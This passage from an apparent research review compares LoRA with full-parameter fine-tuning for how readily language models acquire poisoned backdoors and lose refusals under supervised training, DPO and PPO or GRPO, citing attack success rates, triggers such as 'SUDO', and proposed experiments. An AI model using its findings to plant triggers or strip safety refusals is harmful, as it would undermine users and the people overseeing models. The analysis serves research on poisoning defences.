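| Trigger | SST-2, full | SST-2, LoRA | CR, full | CR, LoRA | AG's News, full | AG's News, LoRA |
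|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare characters | 99.2 | 15.5 | 100 | 55.7 | 98.7 | 49.5 |
| A fixed sentence | 99.8 | 78.2 | 100 | 47.8 | 96.5 | 75.3 |
| A sentence structure | 99.0 | 81.1 | 98.5 | 86.3 | 95.9 | 82.3 |
| The prompt's wording | 99.9 | 37.8 | 99.8 | 29.9 | 82.1 | 65.9 |

Models learned the backdoor better with full-parameter training than with LoRA in all 12 comparisons. Adding more poisoned examples didn't close the gap on SST-2 with the rare-character trigger. LoRA reached 54.6% with 1,500 poisoned examples, while full-parameter training came close to 100% with just over 250. In a separate test, full-parameter training reached 74.3% with only 50.

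Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the small number of weights that an adapter trains. They draw on information bottleneck theory, which holds that a model keeps the features that help it predict the label and discards the rest. They suggest that a model easily discards a trigger when few of its weights can change. In support, they report that the success rate rose from 15.5% to 74.9% when they increased the share of trainable weights from 0.12% to 3.68%, which implies a rank of about 256.

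Another of their results shows that the adapter had enough capacity to hold the backdoor, even though ordinary training had not instilled it. They trained the same kind of adapter with an extra objective that pushed it to imitate a small model already containing the backdoor. Success with the rare-character trigger then rose from 15.5% to 94.9%.

The learning rate may explain why. Zhao and colleagues give a single rate, 0.00002, which is normal for full-parameter training but low for an adapter. The adapters still learned the task, since their clean accuracy was higher than that of full-parameter training in all 12 comparisons. But OPT already encodes a great deal about which words are positive or negative, so a small change is enough to make use of it. Linking a meaningless string to a class is new to the model and may need a larger change.

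These attacks were also unusually hard to learn, because the poisoned examples kept their correct labels. The attacker added the trigger only to examples that already belonged to the chosen class. Once the adapter can classify those examples from their ordinary words, they produce little loss, and the gradient towards the trigger becomes weak. When Zhao and colleagues used wrong labels instead, the gap shrank:

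| Dataset | Full-parameter training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100 | 60.8 |
| CR | 99.8 | 89.2 |
| AG's News | 98.6 | 78.3 |

Preference poisoning usually reverses the annotator's choice, so it more closely resembles these attacks with wrong labels. The large gaps in the main experiment are therefore a poor guide to preference poisoning.

Two other studies also found higher attack success with full-parameter training than with LoRA. One of them, *SCOUT* (2025), proposes a defence against poisoned training data. In its results, average clean accuracy was also 6.3 points higher with full-parameter training, so the adapters had learned less of both the task and the backdoor, as one would expect if they were undertrained.

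*Poison with Style* (2026) used adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 to plant a backdoor that makes a code model write insecure programs. The attack became more successful as the rank rose, which the paper attributes to higher ranks coming closer to full-parameter training. The experiments used the settings of LLaMA-Factory, a training toolkit that sets alpha to twice the rank by default. Under that default, the multiplier on the adapter's update (alpha divided by rank) stays at 2, so each step changes the model more at higher ranks. The result could therefore come from larger updates rather than from the extra directions in which a higher-rank adapter can change the weights.

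If the backdoor is already in the model, however, slow learning helps it survive. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), the attacker poisons BERT's weights before a user fine-tunes it for a task. With a rare-character trigger, the attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time after LoRA training and 77.6% after full-parameter training. *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (2025) studied federated learning, where many participants train one shared model, and found that a well-planted backdoor lasted longer after the attack ended when the adapters had a lower rank. An adapter that changes a model only slightly is bad at both planting and removing a backdoor, so whether LoRA is more robust depends on when the attack happens.

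### A test with the opposite result

Sun and colleagues studied poisoning without a trigger. Their attacker wants the model to mention a particular thing, such as a year or a country, whenever it does one kind of task, and to behave normally otherwise. The training set had 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10 poisoned examples from the target task, which was to write a poem for a given title. They measured attack success as the share of 500 test poems that contained the attacker's word, or any word from the attacker's chosen category.

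They compared the training methods on three models. Each figure is an average over four types of target:

| What they trained | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 9.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Adapters on attention | 41.1 | 47.9 | 40.3 | 43.1 |
| Adapters on attention and feed-forward | 44.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.1 |

The gap is far too large to be noise. Sun and colleagues repeated the LoRA experiments with three different data samples, and the average for each type of attack varied by less than 7 points.

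They attribute the result to "signal dilution". They argue that full-parameter training spreads its updates over all the weights, while LoRA concentrates them in a few directions, where 10 poisoned examples can have more influence. Liang and colleagues argue the opposite, that this smaller space leaves less room for a backdoor, so low rank can't by itself explain both results.

The paper's table also counts against dilution. If dilution were the explanation, adding feed-forward adapters to Llama 3.1 8B should weaken the attack noticeably, because it roughly triples the number of trainable weights. Attack success fell by 4.5 points on Llama but rose by 3.0 on Gemma and 4.5 on Qwen, all within the variation between samples.

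A simpler explanation is that the fully trained models had learned less from the whole dataset, including the poison. Sun and colleagues judged the two methods' models comparable in quality using three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests measure abilities that the models had before training. Across the three models, the scores moved by an average of 0.4 points after full-parameter training and 0.8 points after LoRA. The fully trained models may have barely changed, in which case they would pass these tests and also show little effect from the poison. Loss on held-out examples of the 20 training tasks would show whether this happened.

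### How much the learning rates could explain

Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, while Sun and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for LoRA (0.0001) than for full-parameter training (0.00001). The earlier estimates show how much the learning rate affects the distance each method moves the weights.

Sun and colleagues trained adapters with rank 64 and alpha 128. In a layer 4,096 wide, the formula $\alpha/\sqrt{3rd}$ gives 0.144, so the adapter's first step is as large as a full-parameter step at a learning rate of 0.0000144, which is higher than the 0.00001 they used for full-parameter training. In the idealised case where every gradient is the same rank-one matrix, the adapter therefore changes the weights more than full-parameter training does from the first step, and the gap keeps growing.

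Suppose Zhao and colleagues used an alpha of 16, a common value at rank 8. The adapter's first step in OPT-1.3B, whose layers are 2,048 wide, would then be only 7% as large as the full-parameter step. In the same idealised case, the adapter would need about 3,100 steps to catch up, or seven passes over SST-2 at a batch size of 16.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA learning rate ÷ full-parameter rate | 1 | 10 |
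| First LoRA step ÷ first full-parameter step | 0.07 (if alpha was 16) | 1.4 |
| Steps for LoRA to catch up | about 3,100 | none (ahead from the first step) |
| More successful attack | Full-parameter training | LoRA |

In each study, the attack worked better with the method whose settings moved the weights further. Real gradients are much less regular than this estimate assumes, so these figures show only how different the two setups were.

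Sun and colleagues set the LoRA learning rate at about ten times the full-parameter rate, roughly the ratio that Thinking Machines found best, so their comparison is fairer on that point. But Thinking Machines kept alpha at 32. An alpha of 128 makes the adapter's first step four times as large at the same rank and learning rate, so the best LoRA rate would probably be lower. Both rates could also be wrong even if the ratio between them is right. If 0.00001 was too low for full-parameter training on about 1,000 examples, the fully trained models would still have been undertrained.

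The studies also differ in more than their learning rates. For the rare-character attack on SST-2, Zhao and colleagues poisoned 1,000 of the 6,920 training examples (14%) and measured a choice between two labels. Sun and colleagues poisoned 1% and measured whether a word appeared in a poem of several hundred words. The type of attack could therefore account for some of the reversal. Repeating Sun and colleagues' full-parameter runs at learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.0001 would test whether the learning rate explains the reversal, and would take little compute because each run uses only 1,010 examples. If attack success stayed near 5% while the models learned the clean tasks as well as the adapters did, that would rule out the learning rate as the explanation and provide much better evidence that adapters are easier to poison.

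## What happens when the poisoned objective is DPO?

DPO trains on the gap in likelihood between two responses, so it can fit a poisoned pair by making the rejected response less likely, without making the attacker's preferred response any more likely. This suits an attacker who only wants the model to stop refusing, but may not help one who wants it to produce specific text. Only one DPO attack appears to have published results for both LoRA and full-parameter training. It targeted refusals, and LoRA produced the more harmful model.

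### How the gap grows without the chosen response

In the notation used earlier, the gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_l)-s_\theta(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight. The factor in front of it shrinks as the gap between their implicit rewards grows. The loss depends only on this gap, so a given increase in the gap has the same effect on the loss whether it comes from the chosen response or the rejected one.

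If the chosen response is already likely, almost all of the growth in the log-probability gap between it and the rejected response has to come from the rejected response becoming less likely. Suppose a model gives a helpful reply to a harmless question 90% of the time, a refusal 9% of the time and something else 1% of the time. A training step raises the helpful reply's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) by 1 and lowers the refusal's by 1. The probabilities become 98.3%, 1.3% and 0.4%. The gap grows by 2, of which 1.91 comes from the refusal and 0.09 from the helpful reply. The helpful reply can add at most 0.105 because its probability can't exceed 1, while the refusal's log-probability can fall without limit.

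In practice, DPO often makes the chosen response less likely as well as the rejected one. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M on Anthropic's preference data. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected ones by 26.35, so the gap grew by 14.45. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, a pair whose gap has grown this much still has 38% of its initial weight in the gradient. DPO therefore keeps lowering the probability of a rejected response long after it has become negligible.

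Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's final activation is a single number $h$, and the logits are $h$ for "Yes", $-h$ for "No" and $-2h$ for "Never". Training with DPO to prefer "No" over "Never" widens the gap between their logits, which is $-h+2h=h$, so it raises $h$. Each unit increase in $h$ lowers the logit of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, but raises that of "Yes" by 1.

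The effect is strongest when the model represents the two responses similarly. In a larger test, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response.

The attacker's gain from a poisoned pair therefore depends on what the model produces in place of the rejected response. If the rejected response is a refusal, most of the likely replacements comply with the request. If it is a neutral answer and the attacker wants praise for a brand, the model may just produce another neutral answer.

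### Does a low-rank update make suppression easier?

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO changes a model's activations along almost a single direction. The gap in log-probability between two candidate next words is the dot product of the final activation vector with the difference between the words' output vectors, so the gradient with respect to that activation points along the same difference for every prompt. They found that after DPO on Llama 2 7B, one singular value in the upper layers was far larger than the rest. If suppressing refusals needs only one direction, even a rank-1 adapter might be enough.

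*MetaSteer* (2026) points out that for whole responses this formula is exact only at the position where the two texts first differ. The formula also doesn't imply a common direction across pairs that contrast different words. Refusals are a favourable case for a common direction because many open with the same few words, while helpful answers to different questions have little in common. An adapter tends to learn the strongest shared direction in the gradient first, so it might learn to suppress refusals before it learns much about the chosen answers.

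The evidence for this is thin. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), removing one direction from the activations cut refusal rates from at least 92% to at most 6%, but fine-tuning on a few samples favoured that direction only 2.1 to 2.5 times as much as a random one.

Full-parameter DPO looks very different at first. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after preference training. DPO left 81.4% of the weights of an 8B Tulu 3 model effectively unchanged, yet the changes to its weight matrices averaged 99.8% of the maximum possible rank.

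A nearly full-rank update can still have one dominant direction, because rank counts every direction, however weak. Rounding alone can raise it. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

has rank 1, but if low-precision storage rounds the smallest entry to zero, the rank becomes 2. The sizes of the singular values would show whether the other directions in a fully trained model carry much of the change, and the rank figures don't give them.

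Even a very small adapter can suppress rejected text. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained rank-8 adapters on some of Qwen3.5-4B's attention matrices. The adapters had 0.034% as many parameters as the model. An extra loss term kept the chosen text close to its original probability, while the rejected text became about a million times less likely per token.

Two studies on unpoisoned data found that DPO's effects did not weaken as rank rose. Some weakening might be expected if low rank made suppression easier. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) used DPO to train Mistral 7B to reject off-topic requests, and the effect grew with rank on one task and rose very slightly on another. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), ranks 16 and 64 gave roughly the same results, and a planned full-parameter comparison did not fit in memory.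 A more direct test would be to train a model with LoRA and with full-parameter training until the gaps between chosen and rejected responses are equal, then compare how much of each gap came from the rejected response.

### Ten harmless pairs on Llama 3.1 8B

Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, trained models on ten preference pairs with no harmful content. The pairs taught the models to prefer answering everyday requests over declining them, which a developer might want for good reasons. After training, the models also answered many harmful requests.

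The test used 300 harmful instructions with five sampled answers to each. Attack success is the share of answers that GPT-5-mini judged to promote the user's harmful intention. Llama 3.1 8B scored 11.33% before training. After training, the results were:

| Attack | Loss | Full-parameter training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmless pairs | DPO | 63.33 | 84.56 |
| AOA, which gives the model an obedient persona | Supervised | 23.67 | 64.00 |
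| TenBenign, which trains in two stages | Supervised | 3.67 | 10.00 |

The 21-point difference for DPO is too large to come from the choice of test prompts. Its standard error is about 3.5 points, assuming the two sets of answers are independent and each prompt gives one result. This doesn't include variation between training runs, and Yoon and colleagues don't mention repeating any.

Both TenBenign results are below the untrained model's 11.33%. Neither run made the model more harmful, so these results provide little evidence about LoRA. The gap for AOA is 40 points, almost twice the gap for DPO. LoRA's advantage is therefore not specific to DPO, and Sun and colleagues also found a large advantage with supervised training.

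The training curves for Llama 3.1 8B fit the suppression account. The loss on the preferred answers was low throughout, while the loss on the rejected refusals rose steadily. So did the loss on refusals of harmful requests, which were not in the training data. In a test on GPT-4o, Yoon and colleagues replaced the rejected refusals with other text, and attack success fell from 59.13% to 21.00%. They don't give separate curves for LoRA and full-parameter training, so it is unclear whether LoRA suppressed refusals more strongly.

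The incomplete settings are a bigger problem. For all open-weight models, the appendix lists one learning rate (0.00001), a batch size of 1 and one epoch, so training on ten pairs takes ten updates. It doesn't give the rank or alpha, or say which matrices had adapters. The paper doesn't link to code, and the conference page for Yoon and colleagues' work has only an abstract.

The LoRA result is surprising if the run used those settings. By the earlier estimate, an adapter with rank 8 and alpha 16 lowers the loss on its first step only about 1/440 as much as full-parameter training does at the same learning rate. Ten such steps would hardly change the model, so the adapter probably had a higher learning rate, more steps or a much larger alpha. The settings also don't match another experiment, in which Yoon and colleagues show attack success rising over many training steps on a single pair,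 because one epoch on one pair is only one update.

The model trained with full-parameter updates could also have scored lower because training damaged it. Its learning rate was 20 times the one Mouiche and Bahi used for DPO, and a damaged model may write garbled answers that a judge wouldn't count as harmful. The comparison reports only attack success. Scores for both models on harmless tasks would help rule out such damage.

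This attack also has no trigger, so it removes refusals in general rather than installing a backdoor. All ten pairs train the model to stop refusing, with no clean pairs to teach it to keep refusing. An adapter that readily removes a behaviour everywhere may be no better at learning to remove it only when a trigger is present. Pathmanathan and colleagues did use a trigger with DPO, but they trained only adapters.

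### A learned preference that rarely appears in the output

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a small DPO experiment in which the trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence. The attacker wanted the model to criticise AI without being asked for an opinion. In each poisoned pair, the chosen response was negative about AI and the rejected one gave similar information without the criticism.

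They started from public versions of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B that had already been through supervised fine-tuning on Anthropic's data. They then trained adapters with DPO for one epoch, with 10% of the pairs poisoned:

| Measure | Pythia-2.8B, before | Pythia-2.8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs on which the model prefers the attacker's response | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
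| New AI-related prompts that get a negative answer | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Helpfulness score on clean prompts | 39.4 | 40.4 | 58.2 | 76.5 |

A model "prefers" the attacker's response if it gives that exact text a higher probability than the rejected text. This test is demanding for pairs that the model initially ranks the other way, because the order has to reverse, whereas DPO rewards any widening of the gap relative to the reference model. The order did reverse on almost every pair, so the adapters fitted the poisoned data. The low attack success therefore can't be due to an adapter that was too small or too briefly trained to fit it.

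A model can prefer the attacker's response to the rejected one and still hardly ever produce it. Suppose there are only three possible answers, and training suppresses the rejected one while the other two share its probability in proportion:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral answer, rejected in training | 60% | 0.1% |
| Another neutral answer | 38% | 94.9% |
| Negative answer, chosen in training | 2% | 5.0% |

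Before training, the model favours the rejected answer over the negative one by 30 to 1. Afterwards it favours the negative answer by 50 to 1, but still gives a neutral answer 95% of the time. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that DPO optimises a relative preference and doesn't directly raise the probability of the attacker's response. Their supervised attacks, which do raise it directly, used rank-16 adapters and succeeded on 82% to 100% of new prompts. Those attacks involved different tasks, so comparing them with the DPO attacks doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

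The similarity of the two responses in each pair could have helped or hurt the attack. According to Razin and colleagues, similar responses make the chosen one more likely to lose probability. But Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the gradients from shared words cancel out, especially near the beginning. The remaining signal would then come mostly from the criticism of AI, which is what the attacker wants the model to learn. Separate log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses would show whether the chosen ones became more likely, but Wu and colleagues report only how often one exceeded the other.

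Memorisation is another possible explanation. The preference figures come from pairs in the training set, while the attack success figures come from new prompts. An adapter could have learned the right order for each training pair without learning a general rule about AI. Measuring preference on new pairs would help separate the two explanations:

- **If preference stays near 99% on new pairs**, the rule has generalised, and the weakness lies in turning a preference into generated text.
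- **If it drops sharply**, the adapter has mostly memorised its training pairs.

Neither result would show whether low rank was responsible, because there is no full-parameter run for comparison. If a model trained on all its parameters fit the poisoned pairs equally well and also gave negative answers only 7% of the time, that would suggest the cause is the loss or the data. If it gave them much more often after an equally good fit, low rank would become a plausible cause, provided that both methods had suitable learning rates.

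Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response would test whether the DPO objective limits the attack, without changing the adapter. A large rise in attack success would show that the adapter's rank had not been the limit. Fu and colleagues' strongest DPO attacks, which used the training pipeline that Wu and colleagues adapted, already suggest that adapters don't always leave such a gap.

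The 30% and 7% figures are also uncertain. Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, so the difference between the two models could be partly chance. They give the adapter's rank for their supervised runs but not for DPO.

There may be no study that compares LoRA with full-parameter training when the poisoned objective is IPO or KTO, two methods related to DPO. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the responses, and KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, so findings about DPO may not carry over to them. In Mouiche and Bahi's tests on Pythia-410M, IPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 0.95 and of the rejected responses by about 9.4, much less than DPO did. An attack that works by suppressing refusals could therefore be weaker under IPO, although Razin and colleagues found that IPO also caused likelihood displacement in their one-word tests.

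## What happens when the pipeline uses a reward model and PPO?

Under PPO, the policy learns from its own scored responses, so an adapter's low rank probably matters less than whether the policy ever produces the behaviour the attacker wants. Most of the evidence is indirect. No published study appears to have planted a triggered backdoor both with adapters and with full-parameter training using PPO or GRPO, a related method that compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no value model.

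### Where an adapter can enter

**The reward model** might learn a smaller score gap between harmful and safe responses if its adapter is undertrained, and a small shortfall can matter a great deal. Suppose the SFT model complies with a triggered harmful prompt with probability $p_0$ and otherwise refuses, and the poisoned reward model scores compliance $\Delta R$ higher. The exact solution of the KL-penalised goal then gives a final probability $p$ with

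$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{\Delta R/\beta}$$

With $p_0$ at 0.1% and $\beta$ at 0.3, a reward gap of 2 raises compliance to 44%, but a gap of 1 raises it to only 2.7%. Low rank could also help the attacker if the adapter learns one broad rule about the trigger where full-parameter training memorises individual records, because the policy would then get a more consistent reward.

The policy could fail to learn the backdoor if its adapter changes too little during the run. But an adapter could also produce a stronger backdoor than full-parameter training if the latter is unstable or damages the model's writing.

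The value model predicts the reward, and PPO subtracts that prediction from the actual reward. Suppose compliance earns 2 and refusal earns 0 on triggered prompts. Compliance stays 2 points ahead whether the value model predicts 0 or 1, so in the simplest policy-gradient method, a poor prediction adds noise without changing the average direction of learning. PPO usually mixes predicted values into its advantage estimates, so errors can also bias that direction. A value adapter that fails to recognize the trigger would probably slow the attack, though overestimating the reward could help the attack by pushing the policy away from refusals it has already sampled.

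### When the policy rarely tries the rewarded behaviour

Suppose the reward model has learned the trigger perfectly and gives 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal. At a 5% poisoning rate, Rando and Tramèr's data contain about 2,125 triggered prompts. If the policy complies 0.1% of the time and answers each prompt once, it earns the reward about twice in an epoch. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, it would most likely not earn the reward at all in that epoch. Rando and Tramèr note that more poisoned prompts help the policy explore, which may partly explain why their policies needed more poisoned data than their reward models did.

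The learning signal is also weak when compliance is rare. Let $z$ be the logarithm of the odds of compliance. The expected reward is $p$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. That slope is 0.001 when compliance is 0.1% and 0.25 when it is 50%. Following the slope with small steps, and ignoring the KL penalty, gives these times in arbitrary units:

| Rise in compliance | Time needed |
|---|---|
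| 0.1% to 1% | 905 |
| 1% to 50% | 108 |
| 50% to 90% | 13 |

Nearly 90% of the time passes before compliance reaches 1%. Rank doesn't appear in this calculation. If one training method moves $z$ further per step than another, it shortens all three times by the same factor, so compliance is still below 1% for nearly 90% of the time.

*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, under certain assumptions, the size of the gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. A policy that almost always gives the same answer therefore learns slowly, whatever the reward. The proof covers both adapters and full-parameter training, although the constant depends on which weights are trained.

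Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) observed a similar delay in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*. They used poisoned SFT data to give Qwen3-8B a very weak tendency to send questions to an outside server, then trained it with GRPO on clean data through a rank-32 adapter. The server returned correct answers, so using it earned more reward. The model's use of the server during training stayed at exactly 0% for 144 steps, then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300. When they started from a model trained on less poison, the behaviour did not appear in 600 steps of the same GRPO training. Both runs used the same adapter settings, so the difference between them was not due to rank.

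In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the preference data itself. They trained every weight in the SFT stage, then ran PPO with a rank-128 policy adapter and raised the learning rate to suit LoRA. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's preference pairs had almost no effect on its own. On most of their models, the attack succeeded once they had also poisoned 2% (90) of the refusal examples in the SFT data. With a clean reward model, PPO brought the success rate of the SFT backdoor close to zero, but they conclude that this deactivates the backdoor without erasing it.

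These results fit the explanation that exploration was the bottleneck, because the SFT poison made the policy comply often enough to earn the reward. Sanderson and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and it doesn't account for Qwen3 1.7B, which resisted the combined attack even with 10% of the reward pairs poisoned. Its reward model may have been too small to learn the trigger. Testing the reward model on triggered pairs would show whether it learned the trigger.

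Rando and Tramèr, who probably trained every weight, write that their attack works even when the SFT data are clean. LoRA may not explain why Sanderson and colleagues got a different result. They had trained their starting models on thousands of refusals, so those models probably already complied less often. Their trigger was also an ordinary sentence, while Rando and Tramèr used the out-of-place word "SUDO". Fu and colleagues found that this difference in triggers alone could determine whether an attack through an adapter worked.

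### The closest direct comparison

Feng and colleagues used GRPO to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct harmful, with both full-parameter training and LoRA. Their reward model gave higher scores to more harmful answers, so the experiment had no trigger and no poisoned preference data. The adapters had rank 16 and alpha 32, covered all linear layers, and used a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times the rate for full-parameter training. By the earlier formula, the first LoRA step in a 4,096-wide layer would be about 72% as large as the first full-parameter step.

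| Measure (%) | Before training | Full-parameter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers on HarmBench | 7.75 | 45.00 | 45.00 |
| Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | 5.75 | 78.59 | 77.64 |
| Correct answers to dangerous technical questions | 14.96 | 65.34 | 55.02 |
| Correct answers to school maths problems | 89.40 | 89.20 | 87.80 |

The two methods removed refusals about equally well, with a StrongREJECT gap of three prompts out of 313. The gap on technical questions is larger, at ten points, and Feng and colleagues conclude that full-parameter training is still the more effective attack. The LoRA model may have refused more of these questions or known fewer of the answers, and separate refusal counts would help distinguish the two.

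Feng and colleagues also trained with "SUDO" in 10% of the prompts, but they report results only for a model protected by their defence. It is therefore unknown whether LoRA and full-parameter training would give equal results in a triggered attack.

### Comparisons without poison

*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* reports that LLaMA 7B, trained by PPO with rank-8 adapters, beat an older OpenAI model on 47.5% of 805 instructions. A public model trained with full-parameter updates won 46.7%, and the SFT model both started from won 37.0%. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites this as evidence that LoRA can match or slightly outperform full-parameter training. LoRA's 0.8-point lead is about six instructions, so it is best read as a tie.

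The comparison is also unmatched, because the LoRA run lasted 100 steps while the public model had the equivalent of 40. Lowering alpha from 64 to 1 reduced the adapter's score by about 6 points, which is far more than the gap between the methods and more than half of PPO's gain. Researchers who choose alpha badly in a poisoning study could easily mistake weak training for resistance to the attack.

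*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the methods separately for reward models and policies. Its policies all learned from the same reward model on each task, through a policy-gradient method simpler than PPO. These are the results for PaLM 2 S, the largest of its three text models:

| Trained weights | Reward model accuracy, harmlessness | Reward model accuracy, summaries | Harmless answers from policy | Policy's win rate on summaries |
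|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 76.6 | 78.7 | 96.6 | 87.0 |
| Rank 16 | 75.0 | 77.0 | 96.4 | 86.5 |
| Rank 8 | 79.1 | 77.3 | 97.7 | 85.7 |
| Rank 4 | 78.7 | 79.7 | 96.7 | 84.2 |
| Rank 1 | 76.0 | 77.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 |

Even rank 1 came close to full-parameter training on these tasks, except with the smallest model, whose policy won 48.4% of summary comparisons after full-parameter training but only 31.7% with rank-16 adapters. The experiments always gave the value model the same rank as the policy, so they don't isolate the effect of a low-rank value model.

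Poisoning barely changed the accuracy of Rando and Tramèr's reward models on plain prompts. Two reward models can therefore have similar accuracy even if one has learned the trigger better, so a comparison of adapters has to measure accuracy on triggered prompts separately.

Thinking Machines also found that adapters of very low rank match full-parameter training in reinforcement learning, and argues that this kind of training needs very little capacity. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, keeps the main singular directions of each weight matrix fixed and trains only a few numbers that recombine them. Many matrices can share the same numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on maths problems:

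| Trained parameters | Average score on six maths tests |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Training 196 parameters produced 87% of the improvement from full-parameter training. The full-parameter score comes from another group's paper, so Morris and colleagues' learning-rate search didn't cover it. On a maths-specialised version of the model, training 100,352 parameters produced only 80% of the full improvement.

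Supervised fine-tuning needed more parameters than GRPO. On school maths problems, training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91% with GRPO but only to 83% with supervised fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues suggest that in supervised fine-tuning the model has to store details of each example, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per response.

By the same reasoning, if the policy complies on 1% of 2,125 triggered prompts and the reward only distinguishes compliance from refusal, the rewards for a backdoor carry at most roughly 172 bits. The earlier estimate of capacity for a rank-8 adapter on Llama 2 7B was 40 million bits. Real reward models give graded scores, which carry more information, but the adapter's capacity is still very unlikely to be the limit.

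The maths results may not fully apply to poisoning. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may already have been trained on similar problems, so changing a few parameters could be enough to bring out abilities it already had. A model that stops refusing also uses existing abilities, but it has to learn the link to a meaningless trigger from scratch.

*Structure Over Scale* reports that raising the rank past a threshold in GRPO made the policy collapse permanently at moderate batch sizes. If a backdoor failed at high rank, the researcher would need to check whether the model could still do ordinary tasks.

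### Why nearly full-rank updates don't rule out adapters

Sparsity and rank measure different things. If training changes only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, more than 99.9% of the entries stay the same, but the update can still have rank 4,096. Mukherjee and colleagues measured full-parameter updates that were sparse (few weights changed) yet nearly full rank, which can look like evidence against adapters but isn't necessarily.

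A full-rank update also doesn't show that the task needs one. Suppose a layer has three inputs, the third of which is always zero, and full-parameter training produces this change:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-4&0.1\\0&4&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The update has rank 2, the maximum for a matrix of this shape. Its last column has no effect because it always multiplies zero. Replacing that column with zeros leaves a rank-1 update that changes the outputs in the same way. In a real model, many small changes may similarly have little effect on the behaviour of interest.

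A researcher could test whether a rank-8 update can hold a backdoor by taking a model backdoored through full-parameter training, keeping only the eight strongest directions of each matrix's update, and measuring attack success again. If the backdoor disappears, a rank-8 adapter might still work, because training could find a different low-rank solution.

### Telling low rank apart from the KL penalty

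The KL penalty and low rank can both keep a policy close to its starting point. The penalty reduces the reward as the model's responses move away from those of the starting model. Low rank restricts the directions in which the weights can move but not how far, so even a rank-one update can turn a refusal into compliance.

The KL penalty, unlike LoRA's low-rank constraint, sets a minimum reward gap for learning a backdoor. Raising compliance on triggered prompts from 0.1% to nearly 100% produces a KL divergence of about $\ln 1000$, or 6.9. With $\beta$ at 0.3, this change increases the PPO objective only if the reward model scores compliance at least 2.1 points above refusal.

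*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation* tests PPO with LoRA adapters but no KL penalty. The win rate was 48.2%, slightly higher than with the penalty. By step 180, however, the policy's divergence from the reference was six times as large as with the standard penalty. Low rank alone did not keep the policy close to the reference, although the drift did little harm. Without a full-parameter run that also drops the penalty, it is unclear whether LoRA reduced the drift.

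*Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) reports that divergence increased with the adapter's rank in short GRPO runs on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, which supports the idea that low rank limits drift. Models trained without a KL penalty also kept their accuracy on reasoning tasks, but none of these experiments included a backdoor.

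An experiment to separate the two effects could use one poisoned reward model, after checking that it has learned the trigger. The starting policy should comply on perhaps 5% of triggered prompts, so that a lack of exploration doesn't hide the result. The researcher would choose a learning rate for each method with a clean reward model and then train four policies:

- adapter, with the KL penalty
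- adapter, without it
- every weight, with the KL penalty
- every weight, without it

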